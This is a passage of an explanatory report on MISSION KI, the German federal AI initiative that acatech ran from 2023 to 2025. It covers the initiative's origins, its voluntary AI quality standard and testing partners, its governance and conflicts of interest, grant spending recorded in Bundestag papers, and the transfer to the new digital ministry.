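# MISSION KI: who ran it, who paid for it and how long the funding lasted

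## What was MISSION KI, and why did the government give it to acatech?

MISSION KI was a German federal initiative that worked on quality standards for artificial intelligence, on data sharing and on support for AI start-ups. "KI" is the German abbreviation for AI, and the full title was National Initiative for Artificial Intelligence and Data Economy. acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, built and ran it from May 2023 to December 2025. The federal government paid about €32 million for it, at first through the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) and from 2025 through a new digital ministry. The dates come from acatech's project page, *MISSION KI*, and match the OECD's *MISSION KI* entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

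### From NITD to MISSION KI

MISSION KI came out of the digital strategy of Chancellor Olaf Scholz's government, which guided German digital policy until 2025. Volker Wissing, the minister for digital and transport, presented the strategy at a cabinet retreat in Meseberg on 31 August 2022, as the CDU/CSU opposition noted in a parliamentary question to the federal government. The *Digitalstrategie* (2022) covers the data economy and key technologies in a single chapter on business, work and research, and MISSION KI would cover both subjects too.

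The government designated some projects in the strategy as Hebelprojekte, or lever projects. In *Deutschland digital*, an interview in com! professional, a government official explained that the government pushed these projects across ministries because it expected them to speed up others. Lever status made a project a priority but did not determine who would carry it out.

On 15 May 2023 Wissing launched the initiative as the Nationale Initiative zur KI-basierten Transformation in die Datenökonomie (NITD, National Initiative for AI-based Transformation to the Data Economy). According to acatech's launch release, *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany“*, it was to bring together work on data networks, testing standards and support for AI companies, and to lay a basis for trustworthy and marketable AI applications by the end of 2025. The EU was still negotiating its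 AI Act at the time. Wissing said he was fighting at EU level for clear rules and against technology bans, and that developers in Germany needed easy access to data, clarity about future standards and suitable funding.

The English documents use several terms for lever status. The German release uses "Hebelprojekte". Its English version, acatech's *Wissing launches initiative for AI innovations "Made in Germany"* (2023), uses "flagship projects", and later acatech pages use "lever project" or "key project".

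On 24 November 2023, in Mainz, the initiative dropped the name NITD after six months and took the short name MISSION KI, along with a longer title. The German release, acatech's *Mission KI* (2023), links the short name to the initiative's status as a lever project and gives no other reason for the change. The plans had also grown from one centre for AI quality and innovation, mentioned in May, to two, in Berlin and Kaiserslautern. According to the English release, acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023), a consortium of testing and standards organisations would also prepare a voluntary German quality label for AI.

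### The three areas of work

The first area was linking data spaces. A data space, as acatech defines it, is a decentralised and open infrastructure for exchanging data under common rules and standards. Each company or public body keeps its own data instead of pooling them, and decides who may use them, for what purpose, for how long and on what terms.

The Mobility Data Space, a marketplace for transport data that acatech had set up earlier, shows how this works in practice. A provider posts only a description of its data (metadata) on a portal, and a user who wants the data makes a contract with the provider. For example, the tyre maker Bridgestone uses vehicle data to identify potholes and informs municipalities about the state of their roads, according to acatech's annual report for 2024.

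Similar spaces were under construction in health, energy, finance and other sectors. MISSION KI was to connect them, so that people in one sector could find and use data from another. Companies and public agencies often cannot use existing data, sometimes even data in their own departments, because the formats differ or the interfaces are missing. The project's product was a search engine that finds data sets across sectors and analyses their quality. It was presented at a BMDV conference in December 2024.

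The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, shaped the second area, AI quality and testing. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The recitals in its German text, the *KI-Verordnung*, justify common rules for all high-risk systems by the need to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must already check under EU product law, or because its purpose falls in one of the sensitive fields the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring. AI-based medical devices are a typical case of the first kind, and Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) sets out the duties that come with them in *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025).

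The law requires little of AI systems below the high-risk threshold. Limited-risk systems currently face only transparency duties, according to *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a release from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, which helped write the MISSION KI standard. The initiative aimed to fill this gap. Fraunhofer IAIS (2023), a research institute in the consortium, had already distinguished closely regulated high-risk applications from the rest, for which it intended the voluntary label.

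The resulting quality standard is a self-assessment, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. A company describes its system and works out how much protection the use requires in six dimensions: data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. It then grades observable features of the system from A to D and documents the evidence. The system passes if every criterion reaches the grade required for its protection need, and a high need requires an A. An outside check is optional. According to the OECD entry, a pass means that the company's measures look appropriate. It does not quantify the remaining risk, and it lapses if the system or its purpose changes significantly.

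acatech dates the first publication of the standard to October 2024. The partners presented it again on 26 November 2025, now with a digital testing portal. Two years earlier the association had announced a test seal, in VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023). In its 2025 release VDE described a standard, a portal and a test report, and no longer a seal. The area also had a physical side: the first of the two planned centres opened in Kaiserslautern in July 2024, in partnership with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and advised companies on developing and using AI.

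The third area was support for AI start-ups. According to the launch release, Germany leads in basic AI research, but most successful AI products come from large US firms, a common complaint in Germany. In November 2024 MISSION KI started the AI Founder Fellowship to encourage doctoral students to turn their findings into commercial products or services. It gave them money, workshops, mentors, and access to computing power and databases. The plan of November 2023 had mentioned only non-financial help for researchers who wanted to found a company.

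### An academy with members and senators

acatech is a registered association under German law. It began in 2002 as a council for engineering sciences and became the national academy in 2007, according to acatech's *Transparency*, a page on its legal status and finances. Its basic funding comes in equal parts from the federal government, the sixteen federal states and, once more, the state of Bavaria. In 2021 this came to €3.75 million. All else is project money from public and private sources, and the total for MISSION KI was more than eight times that year's basic funding.

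The federal and state governments have mandated acatech to advise politicians and the public on technology. The academy says it does this independently, on the basis of science and for the common good.

acatech has members and senators. The members are scientists elected by their colleagues for outstanding research, and there were 665 of them in 2023. The senators are leading figures from technology companies, business associations and large research organisations, who advise on strategy and contribute industry's view. There were 112 at the end of 2023, counting companies that hold a seat. According to acatech's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the members' assembly elects twelve people to the Executive Board and six more come from the Senate.

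acatech's mandate to advise does not obviously cover running a programme with centres, software and a fellowship. In its annual report for 2023, acatech placed MISSION KI among its "transfer" projects, which go beyond scientific advice and help put ideas into practice by building networks of companies and research bodies. From October 2024, seventeen months into MISSION KI, transfer projects were to start inside the academy and later move to the acatech Stiftung, a legally separate foundation. acatech wrote that this was to draw a clear line between independent advice and practical projects. However, the project page still lists the academy as the lead for MISSION KI.

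### The reasons for choosing acatech

At the launch, Wissing spoke about the initiative's purpose but did not say why the government chose acatech. The reasons on record, which come mostly from acatech itself, are its neutrality and experience.

According to the launch release, the initiative was to promote data sharing and new business models "als neutrale Instanz", as a neutral body. The phrase applies to acatech only by extension, but acatech has made the claim for itself elsewhere. In an overview of its data projects, acatech calls itself "ideally positioned", as an adviser to politics and society, to bring research, business and society together. On the page about its transport marketplace, the *Mobility Data Space*, acatech says it "guarantees neutrality and independence".

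The argument has some force for data sharing. A carmaker will hesitate to offer its data through a marketplace that a competitor owns, and a non-profit association that sells neither cars nor cloud services is easier for all sides to accept. Testing standards raise a similar worry, since a firm that sells tests has an interest in what a test must contain.

But acatech had close ties to both industry and the ministry. Its senators come largely from companies that develop or use the technology in question, and according to the launch release, more than 100 of them would take an operational part in the work. acatech described MISSION KI as a joint project with the BMDV, and VDE named the two together as having commissioned the test seal. So "neutral" can only mean that no single company was in charge.

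There is a stronger case that the government chose acatech for its experience with the Mobility Data Space. The FDP-Fraktion (2021), the parliamentary group of Wissing's party, noted while in opposition that the federal government had been trying to set up a data space for transport since 2019 and had discussed it at car industry summits in the Chancellery. The transport ministry, which later became the BMDV, commissioned acatech to develop and build it. In May 2021 the academy founded a non-profit operating company, DRM Datenraum Mobilität GmbH, as acatech's *Vernetzter Verkehr* (2021) reports. Several federal states and private and public companies joined as partners that October, and acatech handed the project over to the new company.

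The company still runs the marketplace. Its shareholders include the acatech foundation, Deutsche Bahn and DHL, and the transport ministry still contributes money, according to ERTICO's *DFRS strengthens EU Vision Zero efforts with MDS cooperation*. At the NITD launch, acatech's managing director called the Mobility Data Space a blueprint for further data spaces.

So by 2023 the ministry had already worked with acatech on one project of this kind, and had seen acatech bring competing companies into a joint venture and then withdraw from it. This is probably the best explanation for the choice, but it is an inference. The earlier project covered only the first of the three areas, not the testing of AI systems or the training of founders. It was also weak evidence of a lasting business, because the marketplace began to charge membership fees only in 2025.

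It is unclear whether the ministry considered other bodies. No record of a rival candidate, a call for proposals or a selection procedure has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, since a ministry can weigh candidates without publishing the fact. The testing organisations that joined in November 2023 may have gone through a selection procedure. In its German release, acatech called them an "Angebotspartnerschaft" (bidding partnership), which suggests that they had submitted a joint offer.

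## Who led MISSION KI, and to whom did they answer?

MISSION KI was a project within acatech, which was accountable for it to the federal ministry that funded it. Peyman Khodabakhsh led the project from its launch in May 2023. Manfred Rauhmeier, acatech's managing director until September 2024, spoke for it in public alongside the academy's presidents. Outside organisations did much of the specialist work. Six of them formed a group to write the quality standard, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) helped run one of the two centres.

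### Who could sign for MISSION KI

acatech is a registered association, so a legal board represents it under section 26 of the German Civil Code. The board can sign contracts and employ staff in acatech's name. In May 2024 the *Imprint*, the legal notice on acatech's website, listed three board members: the presidents Jan Wörner and Thomas Weber, and Rauhmeier.

MISSION KI appears in public documents as a project, not as a company or association with its own board. A contract "with MISSION KI" was therefore legally a contract with acatech. The project's staff were probably acatech employees. Their employment contracts are not public, but acatech's launch release listed Khodabakhsh under the academy's name, with an acatech e-mail address. The Mobility Data Space had its own operating company, but MISSION KI stayed with the academy, which had to answer to the ministry for how the project office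 and its contractors used the money.

### From the presidents to the project office

acatech has one president for science, at that time Wörner, and one for industry, Weber. Together with the managing director they formed the Management Board. The larger Executive Board is responsible for strategy, according to acatech's *Executive Board*. There is also a Board of Trustees, which had 21 members in 2024, met every six months and advised on the academy's direction, as acatech explains in its annual report for that year. All these bodies are responsible for the academy as a whole, and acatech does not describe any special duty of theirs towards MISSION KI.

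Khodabakhsh probably reported to Rauhmeier. An organisation chart from July 2024 shows Rauhmeier in charge of both the management office and a division called "Transfer (intern)" (acatech, 2024), and acatech counted MISSION KI among its transfer projects. The chart does not name MISSION KI, so the reporting line is an inference. Rauhmeier had also been the founding managing director of the Mobility Data Space (acatech, *Presidents and Management Board*), so the ministry was dealing with a manager it already knew.

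This arrangement changed in September 2024, when acatech reorganised and decided to move transfer projects to its foundation. Wolfgang Siegel, until then head of administration, became Chief Administrative Officer. Rauhmeier became secretary of a new committee that coordinates the academy, the foundation and acatech's Friends Association. He was due to help open the Berlin centre in January 2025. The invitation, BIFOLD's *Opening of the Innovation and Quality Center (IQZ) for Artificial Intelligence*, gave his title as chairman of the acatech Foundation.

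The evidence suggests that MISSION KI stayed with acatech rather than moving to the foundation with Rauhmeier. Simon Boffen, the deputy project lead, told the internet industry association eco in March 2025 that acatech was implementing the project (*Trusted AI as a Location Advantage*, 2025). The OECD entry also names acatech as the implementing body until December 2025. The foundation may still have taken on part of the work. It is unclear whether Khodabakhsh reported to Siegel, Rauhmeier or someone else after the reorganisation.

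The presidents changed as well. Fraunhofer AISEC, the research institute that computer scientist Claudia Eckert directed, announced after her election that she would take over from Wörner on 1 July 2025. Of the three people on the legal board in May 2024, only Weber was still there when the funding ended. Siegfried Russwurm succeeded him on 1 April 2026, according to acatech (2026). The current version of acatech's *Imprint* lists Eckert, Russwurm and Siegel.

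The project office was more stable. acatech's project page still lists Khodabakhsh as project lead. Boffen was deputy project lead by March 2025, but the date of appointment is not on record. No named heads of the three areas of work have been found. Some of the work was done in-house. Boffen described how "our team" analysed what medium-sized companies needed from AI and matched them with start-ups, first in Heilbronn in July 2024.

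At the launch, acatech promised its senators an operational role in MISSION KI, but it did not repeat the promise when it presented the partners in November 2023. The only trace of that role is a discussion at the Senate's annual meeting in Munich in June 2024, which is much less than acatech had promised. MISSION KI was one of the main topics there, alongside quantum computing and AI for competitiveness. Individual senators or their companies may have helped without any public mention, but there is no evidence that the Senate helped to run the project.

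### What the ministry could check

acatech's releases describe the federal money with the verb "fördern", the usual German word for giving a grant. A grant differs from an ordinary purchase. The ministry does not buy a product for itself but supports a project that the recipient carries out, and sections 23 and 44 of the Federal Budget Code set the terms.

The applicant submits a plan with costs and a timetable. If the ministry agrees, it issues a grant notice (Zuwendungsbescheid), which fixes the purpose, period, maximum sum and conditions. During the project, the recipient draws the money in stages, accounts for it and reports important changes. Afterwards, the recipient submits a proof of use (Verwendungsnachweis), which contains a report on the results and a statement of income and spending. The ministry checks this proof and can reclaim money spent on other things. It must also assess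 whether the grant achieved its purpose. The Federal Court of Audit can audit both the ministry and the recipient.

Public documents on MISSION KI give the grant's purpose, total and period, and the ministry responsible. The grant notice, interim reports and proof of use have not been found. Ministries seldom publish such papers, so their absence does not suggest that the ministry failed to check how the money was used. Under the standard conditions, a recipient has six months after a project ends to submit the final proof of use. If these conditions applied to MISSION KI, the proof was due in mid-2026, by which time Wörner, Rauhmeier and Weber had all left acatech's legal board.

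As acatech's partner in the joint project, the ministry also seems to have had a say in where the work took place and with whom. Daniela Schmitt, economics minister of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, said in acatech's November 2023 release that the federal government had chosen Kaiserslautern for one of the centres. Aussiedlerbote's news report *Wissing* quotes the federal minister as saying it had been "my idea" to involve DFKI, which has a site in Kaiserslautern, more closely. The report is a repost on a minor news site, but it is consistent with Schmitt's remark.

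A ministry that has helped to design a project is not a detached judge of it. A steering committee or an advisory board with outside members could have made oversight of MISSION KI somewhat more independent, but no evidence of either has been found.

### The partners who wrote the quality standard

acatech presented six partners in November 2023: AI Quality & Testing Hub, CertifAI, Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and VDE. Between them they covered research, auditing and consulting, technical standards, and product testing.

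Some partners brought material they had already developed. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the researcher Maximilian Poretschkin said that the institute's catalogue of AI tests, which it had tried out with companies, would be one basis for the work. According to the OECD entry, the finished criteria draw on three main sources. Two come from partners, the Fraunhofer catalogue and VDE SPEC 90012. The third is a catalogue for AI cloud services from the Federal Office for Information Security.

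How acatech chose the group is only partly clear. Recipients of large federal grants must normally follow public procurement rules when they buy services with the money. This fits the term "bidding partnership" and makes it more likely that the six made a joint offer. If they did, acatech chose the group as a whole, and the members had largely chosen each other. Neither acatech nor Fraunhofer IAIS gave the selection criteria, the price or the number of rival bids in their releases. Rauhmeier said only that acatech was bringing together "the best partners".

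The six partners were also not fully independent of each other. CertifAI was a joint venture of the testing company DEKRA, PwC Germany and a start-up fund of the city of Hamburg, according to DEKRA's *Reliable AI will revolutionize the automotive industry*. Competition authorities had cleared the venture only in June 2023, according to *Way cleared for international certification provider for AI* (2023) by CMS, the law firm that advised DEKRA. PwC therefore took part both directly and as a co-founder of CertifAI. Hendrik Reese, who was responsible for the project at PwC, spoke for the partners in acatech's release. This may mean PwC coordinated the group, but acatech did not name a lead partner.

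When VDE presented the finished standard in November 2025, it named the other five organisations, including itself, but left out CertifAI without giving a reason. Fraunhofer IAIS's undated page *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* includes CertifAI, but it describes the work as ongoing and may be older. CertifAI may have left the group, or VDE may have omitted it for some other reason. The company did take part at first. Its chief technology officer, Jan Zawadzki, told DEKRA's magazine that it belonged to the expert group defining the test criteria.

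### The centres in Kaiserslautern and Berlin

The two centres had different hosts and tasks. acatech and DFKI jointly ran the Kaiserslautern centre, according to Hannover Messe's *New institution pushes the pace for "AI Made in Germany"* (2024). It was based at DFKI, which supplied the research expertise. The centre held workshops for companies and start-ups and offered individual advice, including quality checks of specific AI applications.

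DFKI also used the centre for its own research on testing. DFKI's *Mission KI Innovation- and Quality Center (IQZ) Kaiserslautern* adds "TrustifAI – Health and Wellbeing" to the centre's name. DFKI says it was developing test procedures there, in particular for high-risk uses, and planned to try them in five medical applications. The voluntary standard covers only uses below the high-risk threshold, so the project was working on both high-risk and lower-risk uses.

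The Berlin centre was a public exhibition in the German Museum of Technology (Deutsches Technikmuseum). The museum provided the space and MISSION KI was responsible for the content, according to the museum's *A new guest in our museum*. Visitors could try out AI applications, and there were programmes for school classes. One exhibit replaced the faces in camera recordings with artificial ones to protect people's privacy, according to heise online's *Mission trust*. The museum announced from the start that the exhibition would run only until 21 December 2025.

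### Testing firms as authors of the test

Several partners earn money in the field they wrote the standard for. VDE offers testing, certification and consulting. CertifAI's founders set it up to test and certify AI products. Fraunhofer IAIS sells assessments of AI systems and lists its work for MISSION KI among its references.

Such firms could write criteria that match their own catalogues, which would give them a head start over competitors. They could make the procedure so complicated that small companies need a consultant to complete it. Or they could make the standard easy to meet, because a standard that most clients pass is easier to sell. There is no evidence that any partner did any of this.

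acatech also had links to the testing industry. On its page about the Executive Board, it discloses that Weber sits on the advisory board of DEKRA e.V., the association behind the testing company, and that another member, Karen Pittel, sits on the board of TÜV Süd e.V. The page dates from 2026 and does not show whether either held the post in 2023. Nothing indicates that they took part in choosing the partners.

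There is still a good case for using these firms. In 2023 few people had practical experience of testing AI systems, and most of them worked for testing companies, consultancies and research institutes. acatech had no testing laboratory of its own. People who had never tested a system might have written requirements that nobody could check. The mix of partners also offered some protection, since a research institute has little reason to accept criteria that favour a consultancy. PwC's stake in CertifAI weakens this argument, however.

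The standard's design further limits the conflict by reducing what a partner could gain, whether or not acatech intended it as a safeguard. Companies can assess themselves, so they do not have to buy a test. The criteria draw partly on a public authority's catalogue, and the software that guides users through the assessment is open source, so outsiders can inspect it and competitors can use it. However, an outside check is still possible, and if customers or investors come to expect one, the partners are well placed to sell it. acatech and Fraunhofer IAIS mentioned no rules on conflicts of interest when they presented the group.

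*Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) examines voluntary AI certificates from the consumer's point of view. It does not discuss MISSION KI, but Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS was a co-author. Baeva and her colleagues warned that companies that assess themselves may set low thresholds, pick convenient criteria and test too little, and they recommended independent testing organisations instead. They cited a study of sustainability labels on large German shopping sites, which found that only 14 per cent of the labelled products carried a credible label checked by a third party, while two thirds carried one that the maker or retailer had invented.

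The lack of an outside check best protects MISSION KI's standard from the partners' commercial interests, because such a check would create business for testing firms, but it also makes a pass less convincing. Baeva and colleagues proposed another remedy without this drawback, involving consumer organisations and other social groups in developing the tests. None of the six partners was a consumer organisation.

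## How much money did it get, and how was it spent?

The federal government announced €32 million for MISSION KI at the launch in May 2023, and acatech's current project page lists €32.5 million. By 1 July 2024, the latest date for which detailed figures have been found, the ministry had paid out about €4.9 million, or 15 per cent of the total, although some 43 per cent of the project's time had passed. No final figures for 2024 or 2025 have been found, nor has a breakdown of how acatech divided the money.

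### One sum, rounded in two ways

The two totals are probably the same sum, rounded differently. The government's budget figures, set out below, add up to €32.451 million, which is €32 million to the nearest million and €32.5 million to one decimal place. In March 2025 the deputy project lead still gave €32 million in the interview with eco, and no announcement of an increase has been found.

Both totals cover only federal money, so the full cost of MISSION KI may have been higher than the grant. Neither acatech nor the ministry stated whether the academy or its partners added funds of their own. The German Museum of Technology, for example, provided the space for the Berlin centre, but it is unclear whether the museum charged rent.

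### The figures the government gave parliament

In September 2024 the government answered parliamentary questions about its digital spending. A table in the answer, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/12829*, lists the initiative as "NITD (Mission KI)", so the ministry was still using the initiative's first name ten months after acatech had dropped it.

| NITD (Mission KI) | € million |
|---|---|
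| Planned for 2023 | 7.622 |
| Paid in 2023 | 1.952 |
| Planned for 2024 | 15.359 |
| Paid in 2024, up to 1 July | 2.986 |
| Committed for 2025 | 15.140 |
| Committed for 2026, 2027 and 2028 | 0 |

Planned spending (Soll) is the amount the budget sets aside for a year. Actual spending (Ist) is what the ministry paid out, which can differ from what acatech and its partners had spent by the same date. Committed funds (gebundene Mittel) are sums the government had already contracted to pay.

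The original table is in thousands of euros and uses the German point as a thousands separator, so "7.622" means €7.622 million. The planned 2024 figure for a pilot project called Codefy is 115.311, which would be €115 million by this convention but is presumably €115,311. The MISSION KI row does not seem to have this problem, since its figures fit the announced total. The row appears twice in the paper, the second time in a list of mostly AI projects, but the amounts are identical and should not be added together.

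The government left several cells in the row empty, including the difference between planned and actual spending in 2023 and the amount for MISSION KI in the 2025 draft budget.

### A slow first year

The ministry paid out 26 per cent of the money planned for 2023 and left €5.67 million unspent. In the first half of 2024, it paid out 19 per cent of the money planned for that year.

Payments rose from an average of about €260,000 a month between the launch and the end of 2023 to about €500,000 a month in the first half of 2024. That was still below the roughly €1 million a month needed to spread the grant evenly over the whole project. About €27.5 million remained on 1 July 2024. To pay all of it by the end of 2025, the ministry had to average about €1.5 million a month, three times the pace of the previous six months.

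Judging by the totals, the ministry probably moved the €5.67 million left unspent in 2023 into later years rather than cancelling it. The plans for 2023 and 2024 and the commitment for 2025 add up to €38.1 million, far more than the grant. Replacing the 2023 plan with the sum actually paid that year reduces the total to €32.451 million, which matches the figure on acatech's page.

The ministry could have done this in two ways. It could have used "Ausgabereste", or spending residues, which are unspent funds that German ministries can sometimes carry into the next year. The same table shows that the ministry used residues to give €3.6 million to a digital test site for railways in the Erzgebirge, which had no planned money for 2023. Or it could have asked parliament for a larger sum in the 2025 budget. The empty cells make it impossible to tell which it did.

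The delay does not seem to have reduced MISSION KI's grant, but it pushed the spending towards the end. The commitment for 2025 was 47 per cent of the total. If the ministry also spent less than planned in 2024, as the first six months suggest, even more money would have moved into 2025 or gone unused.

### Why the money moved slowly

The plan itself may be part of the explanation. The €7.6 million planned for 2023 comes to about €1 million for each month after the mid-May launch, which is the average for the whole project. If officials planned for that rate, they expected MISSION KI to run at full speed from its first day. They may instead have set the figure before they knew the launch date and counted on a full year. In that case, a proportionate sum for the seven and a half months would have been about €4.8 million, and the ministry paid only 41 per cent of that.

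Tendering is the cause with the best evidence. acatech presented the six partners for the quality standard only five weeks before the end of 2023. If it signed their contracts shortly before that, they can't have billed much that year. acatech probably chose them through a formal procedure, which takes months. It is not known when acatech opened the tender or signed the contracts.

The partners were already in place in the first half of 2024, so choosing them cannot explain the spending in that period. However, the two centres, the matchmaking events, the fellowship and the search engine all started or appeared after the government's cut-off date of 1 July. Preparing a centre or writing software costs money before there is a visible result, but running costs and grants to fellows come only once the work has begun.

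Late invoices probably played a part too. Contractors usually bill after they deliver, and the standard conditions for federal grants let a recipient request money only shortly before it has to make a payment. The ministry's payments therefore come later than the work. No invoice or payment schedule for MISSION KI has been found, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Other ministry projects also received much less than planned in 2023, according to the Deutscher Bundestag paper. The project listed as "MDS", presumably the Mobility Data Space, received 39 per cent of its planned money, and AIAMO, another project on the AI list, received 31 per cent. This makes it less likely that the cause lay with acatech's management of MISSION KI alone. By mid-2024, however, the two projects had received 46 and 34 per cent of that year's planned money, compared with 19 per cent for MISSION KI. The mFUND,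 a much larger funding programme, did pay out all the money planned under its main budget line in 2023.

Little evidence supports slow hiring as an explanation. MISSION KI had a project lead from the first day. According to its annual reports, acatech employed 212 people in 2023 and 216 in 2024. These figures cover the whole academy and do not show how many people worked on MISSION KI, when they started or how many posts were vacant.

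### No commitments beyond 2025

The zeros for 2026 to 2028 fit the end date that acatech announced at the launch. They mean that, as of 1 July 2024, the government was not contractually obliged to pay anything for MISSION KI after December 2025. The government could still decide later to extend it or pay for a successor, which would be a matter for the new digital ministry's budgets.

By the same date, the ministry had already committed €2.6 million to the MDS project for 2026 and €3.3 million to the AIAMO project, so a rule against committing money that far ahead cannot alone explain the zeros for MISSION KI. A year and a half before the project's end, its staff and partners had no assurance of federal money beyond the original term.

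### Who received the money

acatech received the grant, but it must have passed a good part of it on. Suppose an employee costs €100,000 a year, including overheads. This is a rough assumption, but at that rate the €15.4 million planned for 2024 would have paid for more than 150 people, about 70 per cent of acatech's entire staff. The academy's headcount rose by only four that year. Unless most of its existing staff were already working on MISSION KI, the plan must have set aside large sums for outside contractors, equipment, rent or grants to founders.

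The grant had to cover acatech's project office, the work on the quality standard, two centres, the search engine, the testing portal, the fellowship and a series of events. No amounts have been found for any of these, or for any of the three areas of work as a whole. At the launch and on its project page, acatech gave only a single sum for everything.

Without a breakdown of the spending, readers cannot compare the cost of the quality standard with that of the exhibition in Berlin, or work out what the government spent on each start-up in the fellowship. The amount that the testing and consulting firms earned from writing the standard is also unknown. That figure would help to judge how strong their commercial interest in the project was.

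Some of the missing figures may be in public documents. Notices of large public contracts sometimes include the price and the winner, and could show what the six partners received. On its transparency page, acatech also refers readers to the annual monitoring reports that federal science law requires on how it uses its funds. No such report covering MISSION KI has been found. The final proof of use should also contain the figures, but it has not been found either.

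### The grant beside acatech's other income

acatech's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 give no figure for total income. The fullest account found is for 2022, the year before MISSION KI began, and comes from the parliament's lobby register, where organisations that try to influence federal politics must disclose their finances. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), acatech received about €13.5 million in project grants from federal and state bodies that year, €3.7 million in basic funding and €0.6 million from the EU. Together this comes to about €17.8 million, not counting private money.

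The grant for MISSION KI was nearly twice acatech's public income in 2022. Spread over the life of the project, it came to about €12 million a year, or two thirds of that income. The amount planned for 2024 alone was more than the total project grants acatech received from federal and state bodies in 2022.

MISSION KI's share of acatech's public income was much smaller at first. The €1.95 million that the ministry paid in 2023 equalled 11 per cent of acatech's public income in the previous year. If the ministry had paid the full planned amount in 2024 and acatech's other public income had stayed at its 2022 level, MISSION KI would have supplied about 46 per cent of the total. Given the slow first half, the actual share for 2024 was probably lower, and the share may have peaked in 2025.

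Although the grant made up a large share of acatech's income, the part passed on to partners did not pay for acatech's own staff or advisory work. It is unclear whether any of the grant moved to the acatech foundation after the reorganisation in autumn 2024. acatech did not clarify this in the foreword to its 2024 annual report.

acatech's basic funding did not depend on MISSION KI. It was €3.75 million in 2024, the same as in 2021. For 2025, the federal and state governments appear to have planned €6.3 million for the academy, according to the federal research ministry's chart *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025*. The €15.1 million committed to MISSION KI for that year was more than twice as much, so the end of the grant left a large gap in the academy's project income. It is not known how many jobs depended on that money.

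## What changed with the new digital ministry, and what happened when the funding period ended?

On 6 May 2025, the new government created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), which took over digital policy and the funding of MISSION KI from the transport ministry. The funding amount, end date and project lead stayed the same. The project ended in December 2025 as planned, about five weeks after the partners presented the finished quality standard. No extension or successor is known.

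### The decree of 6 May 2025

Friedrich Merz became chancellor on 6 May 2025 and signed a decree the same day that redistributed tasks among the federal ministries. The decree took effect immediately, according to its text in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers*, 2025). The BMDV lost its digital tasks and became the Federal Ministry for Transport. Karsten Wildberger took charge of the new digital ministry, the BMDS.

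A chancellor can reorganise ministries in this way without a vote in parliament. Olaf Scholz had done so in December 2021, when he moved practical digital projects from the Chancellery to the BMDV, as members of parliament recalled in a question (Bundestag, 2024). Responsibility for federal digital projects moved twice in less than four years.

Merz formed the BMDS by decree from parts of the Chancellery and five ministries. The transport ministry gave up "digital and data policy" and "digital infrastructures". The decree has no general entry for AI, but Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, counted AI among the new ministry's tasks the next day.

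MISSION KI does not appear in the decree, but it belonged to digital and data policy, so legal responsibility for it almost certainly passed to the BMDS on 6 May. The practical handover of files, officials and money probably took longer, since the ministries had until 1 August to settle the details. No separate transfer date for MISSION KI has been found.

The BMDS also replaced the justice ministry as the lead ministry for implementing the EU AI Act in Germany. It had paid for the quality standard, a voluntary standard for AI systems below the Act's high-risk threshold, and was now well placed to recommend it in guidance on the Act. It is unclear whether it has done so.

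### A ministry without its own budget

The federal budget has numbered sections (Einzelpläne), usually one per ministry. The transport ministry has Section 12, and the BMDS received Section 24. Section 24 was almost empty for most of 2025. Wildberger (2025), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, told parliament on 10 July that his ministry still lacked its own budget. He was negotiating the details of the decree with the Chancellery and the five ministries, and had to finish before he could put the section together.

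The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) reported on 1 October that the BMDS had still not concluded its agreements with the other ministries, two months after the deadline. According to the court's *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025), the finance ministry and the BMDS had agreed that they could still change the budget section up to the budget committee's final session on 13 November.

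The *Bundeshaushaltsplan 2026* lists only €11.2 million for 2025 in Section 24, the BMDS's section of the budget, and that section's two chapters covered the ministry's own administration. The government had committed €15.1 million to MISSION KI for 2025, the project's last year, which was more than the whole section. Although the BMDS was the funder, most of the money must have come from another ministry's section, almost certainly the transport ministry's.

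For 2026, section 24 grew to €1,359.6 million. Much of the increase came from tasks that other ministries had previously paid for. In November 2025 the finance ministry proposed two grant lines for AI in the new section, in the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Bereinigungssitzung zum Haushaltsentwurf 2026 am 13. November 2025* (2025):

| Proposed grant line | For 2026 (€ million) | Of which moved from another ministry | Commitments allowed for 2027–2029 |
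|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign data infrastructure and AI | 89.0 | 19.0 (economics) | 160.2 |
| Innovative applications of AI | 26.0 | 17.4 (transport) | 46.8 |

MISSION KI may have received its money from the transport ministry's part of the second line. That part was the ministry's grant line for AI, and the government had listed MISSION KI among mostly AI projects in 2024, but no document confirms the link. The finance ministry did not mention MISSION KI under either heading. This does not rule out a payment to acatech or a successor, because a budget line covers a purpose rather than a single project.

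The proposal's two budget lines for AI total €115 million for 2026, more than seven times the largest amount the government had planned for MISSION KI in any year. A general shortage of AI funding at the BMDS is therefore unlikely to explain why MISSION KI was not extended.

However, money from the 2020 pandemic stimulus package was running out. The Bundesrechnungshof gave this as one reason why the transport ministry's former chapter for digital infrastructure was shrinking by about a quarter in the 2026 draft budget. The package had included funds for innovative AI applications. If MISSION KI drew on those funds, its end date may have followed from the end of the package.

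The government's draft of the 2027 budget was the first to include a section for the digital ministry, according to Bitkom (2026). The 2026 draft had no such section, and parliament added it during its deliberations in autumn 2025. Bitkom put the growth of the ministry's core budget at about 6 per cent. It is unclear whether the 2027 budget includes funding for a successor to MISSION KI.

### What changed for the project

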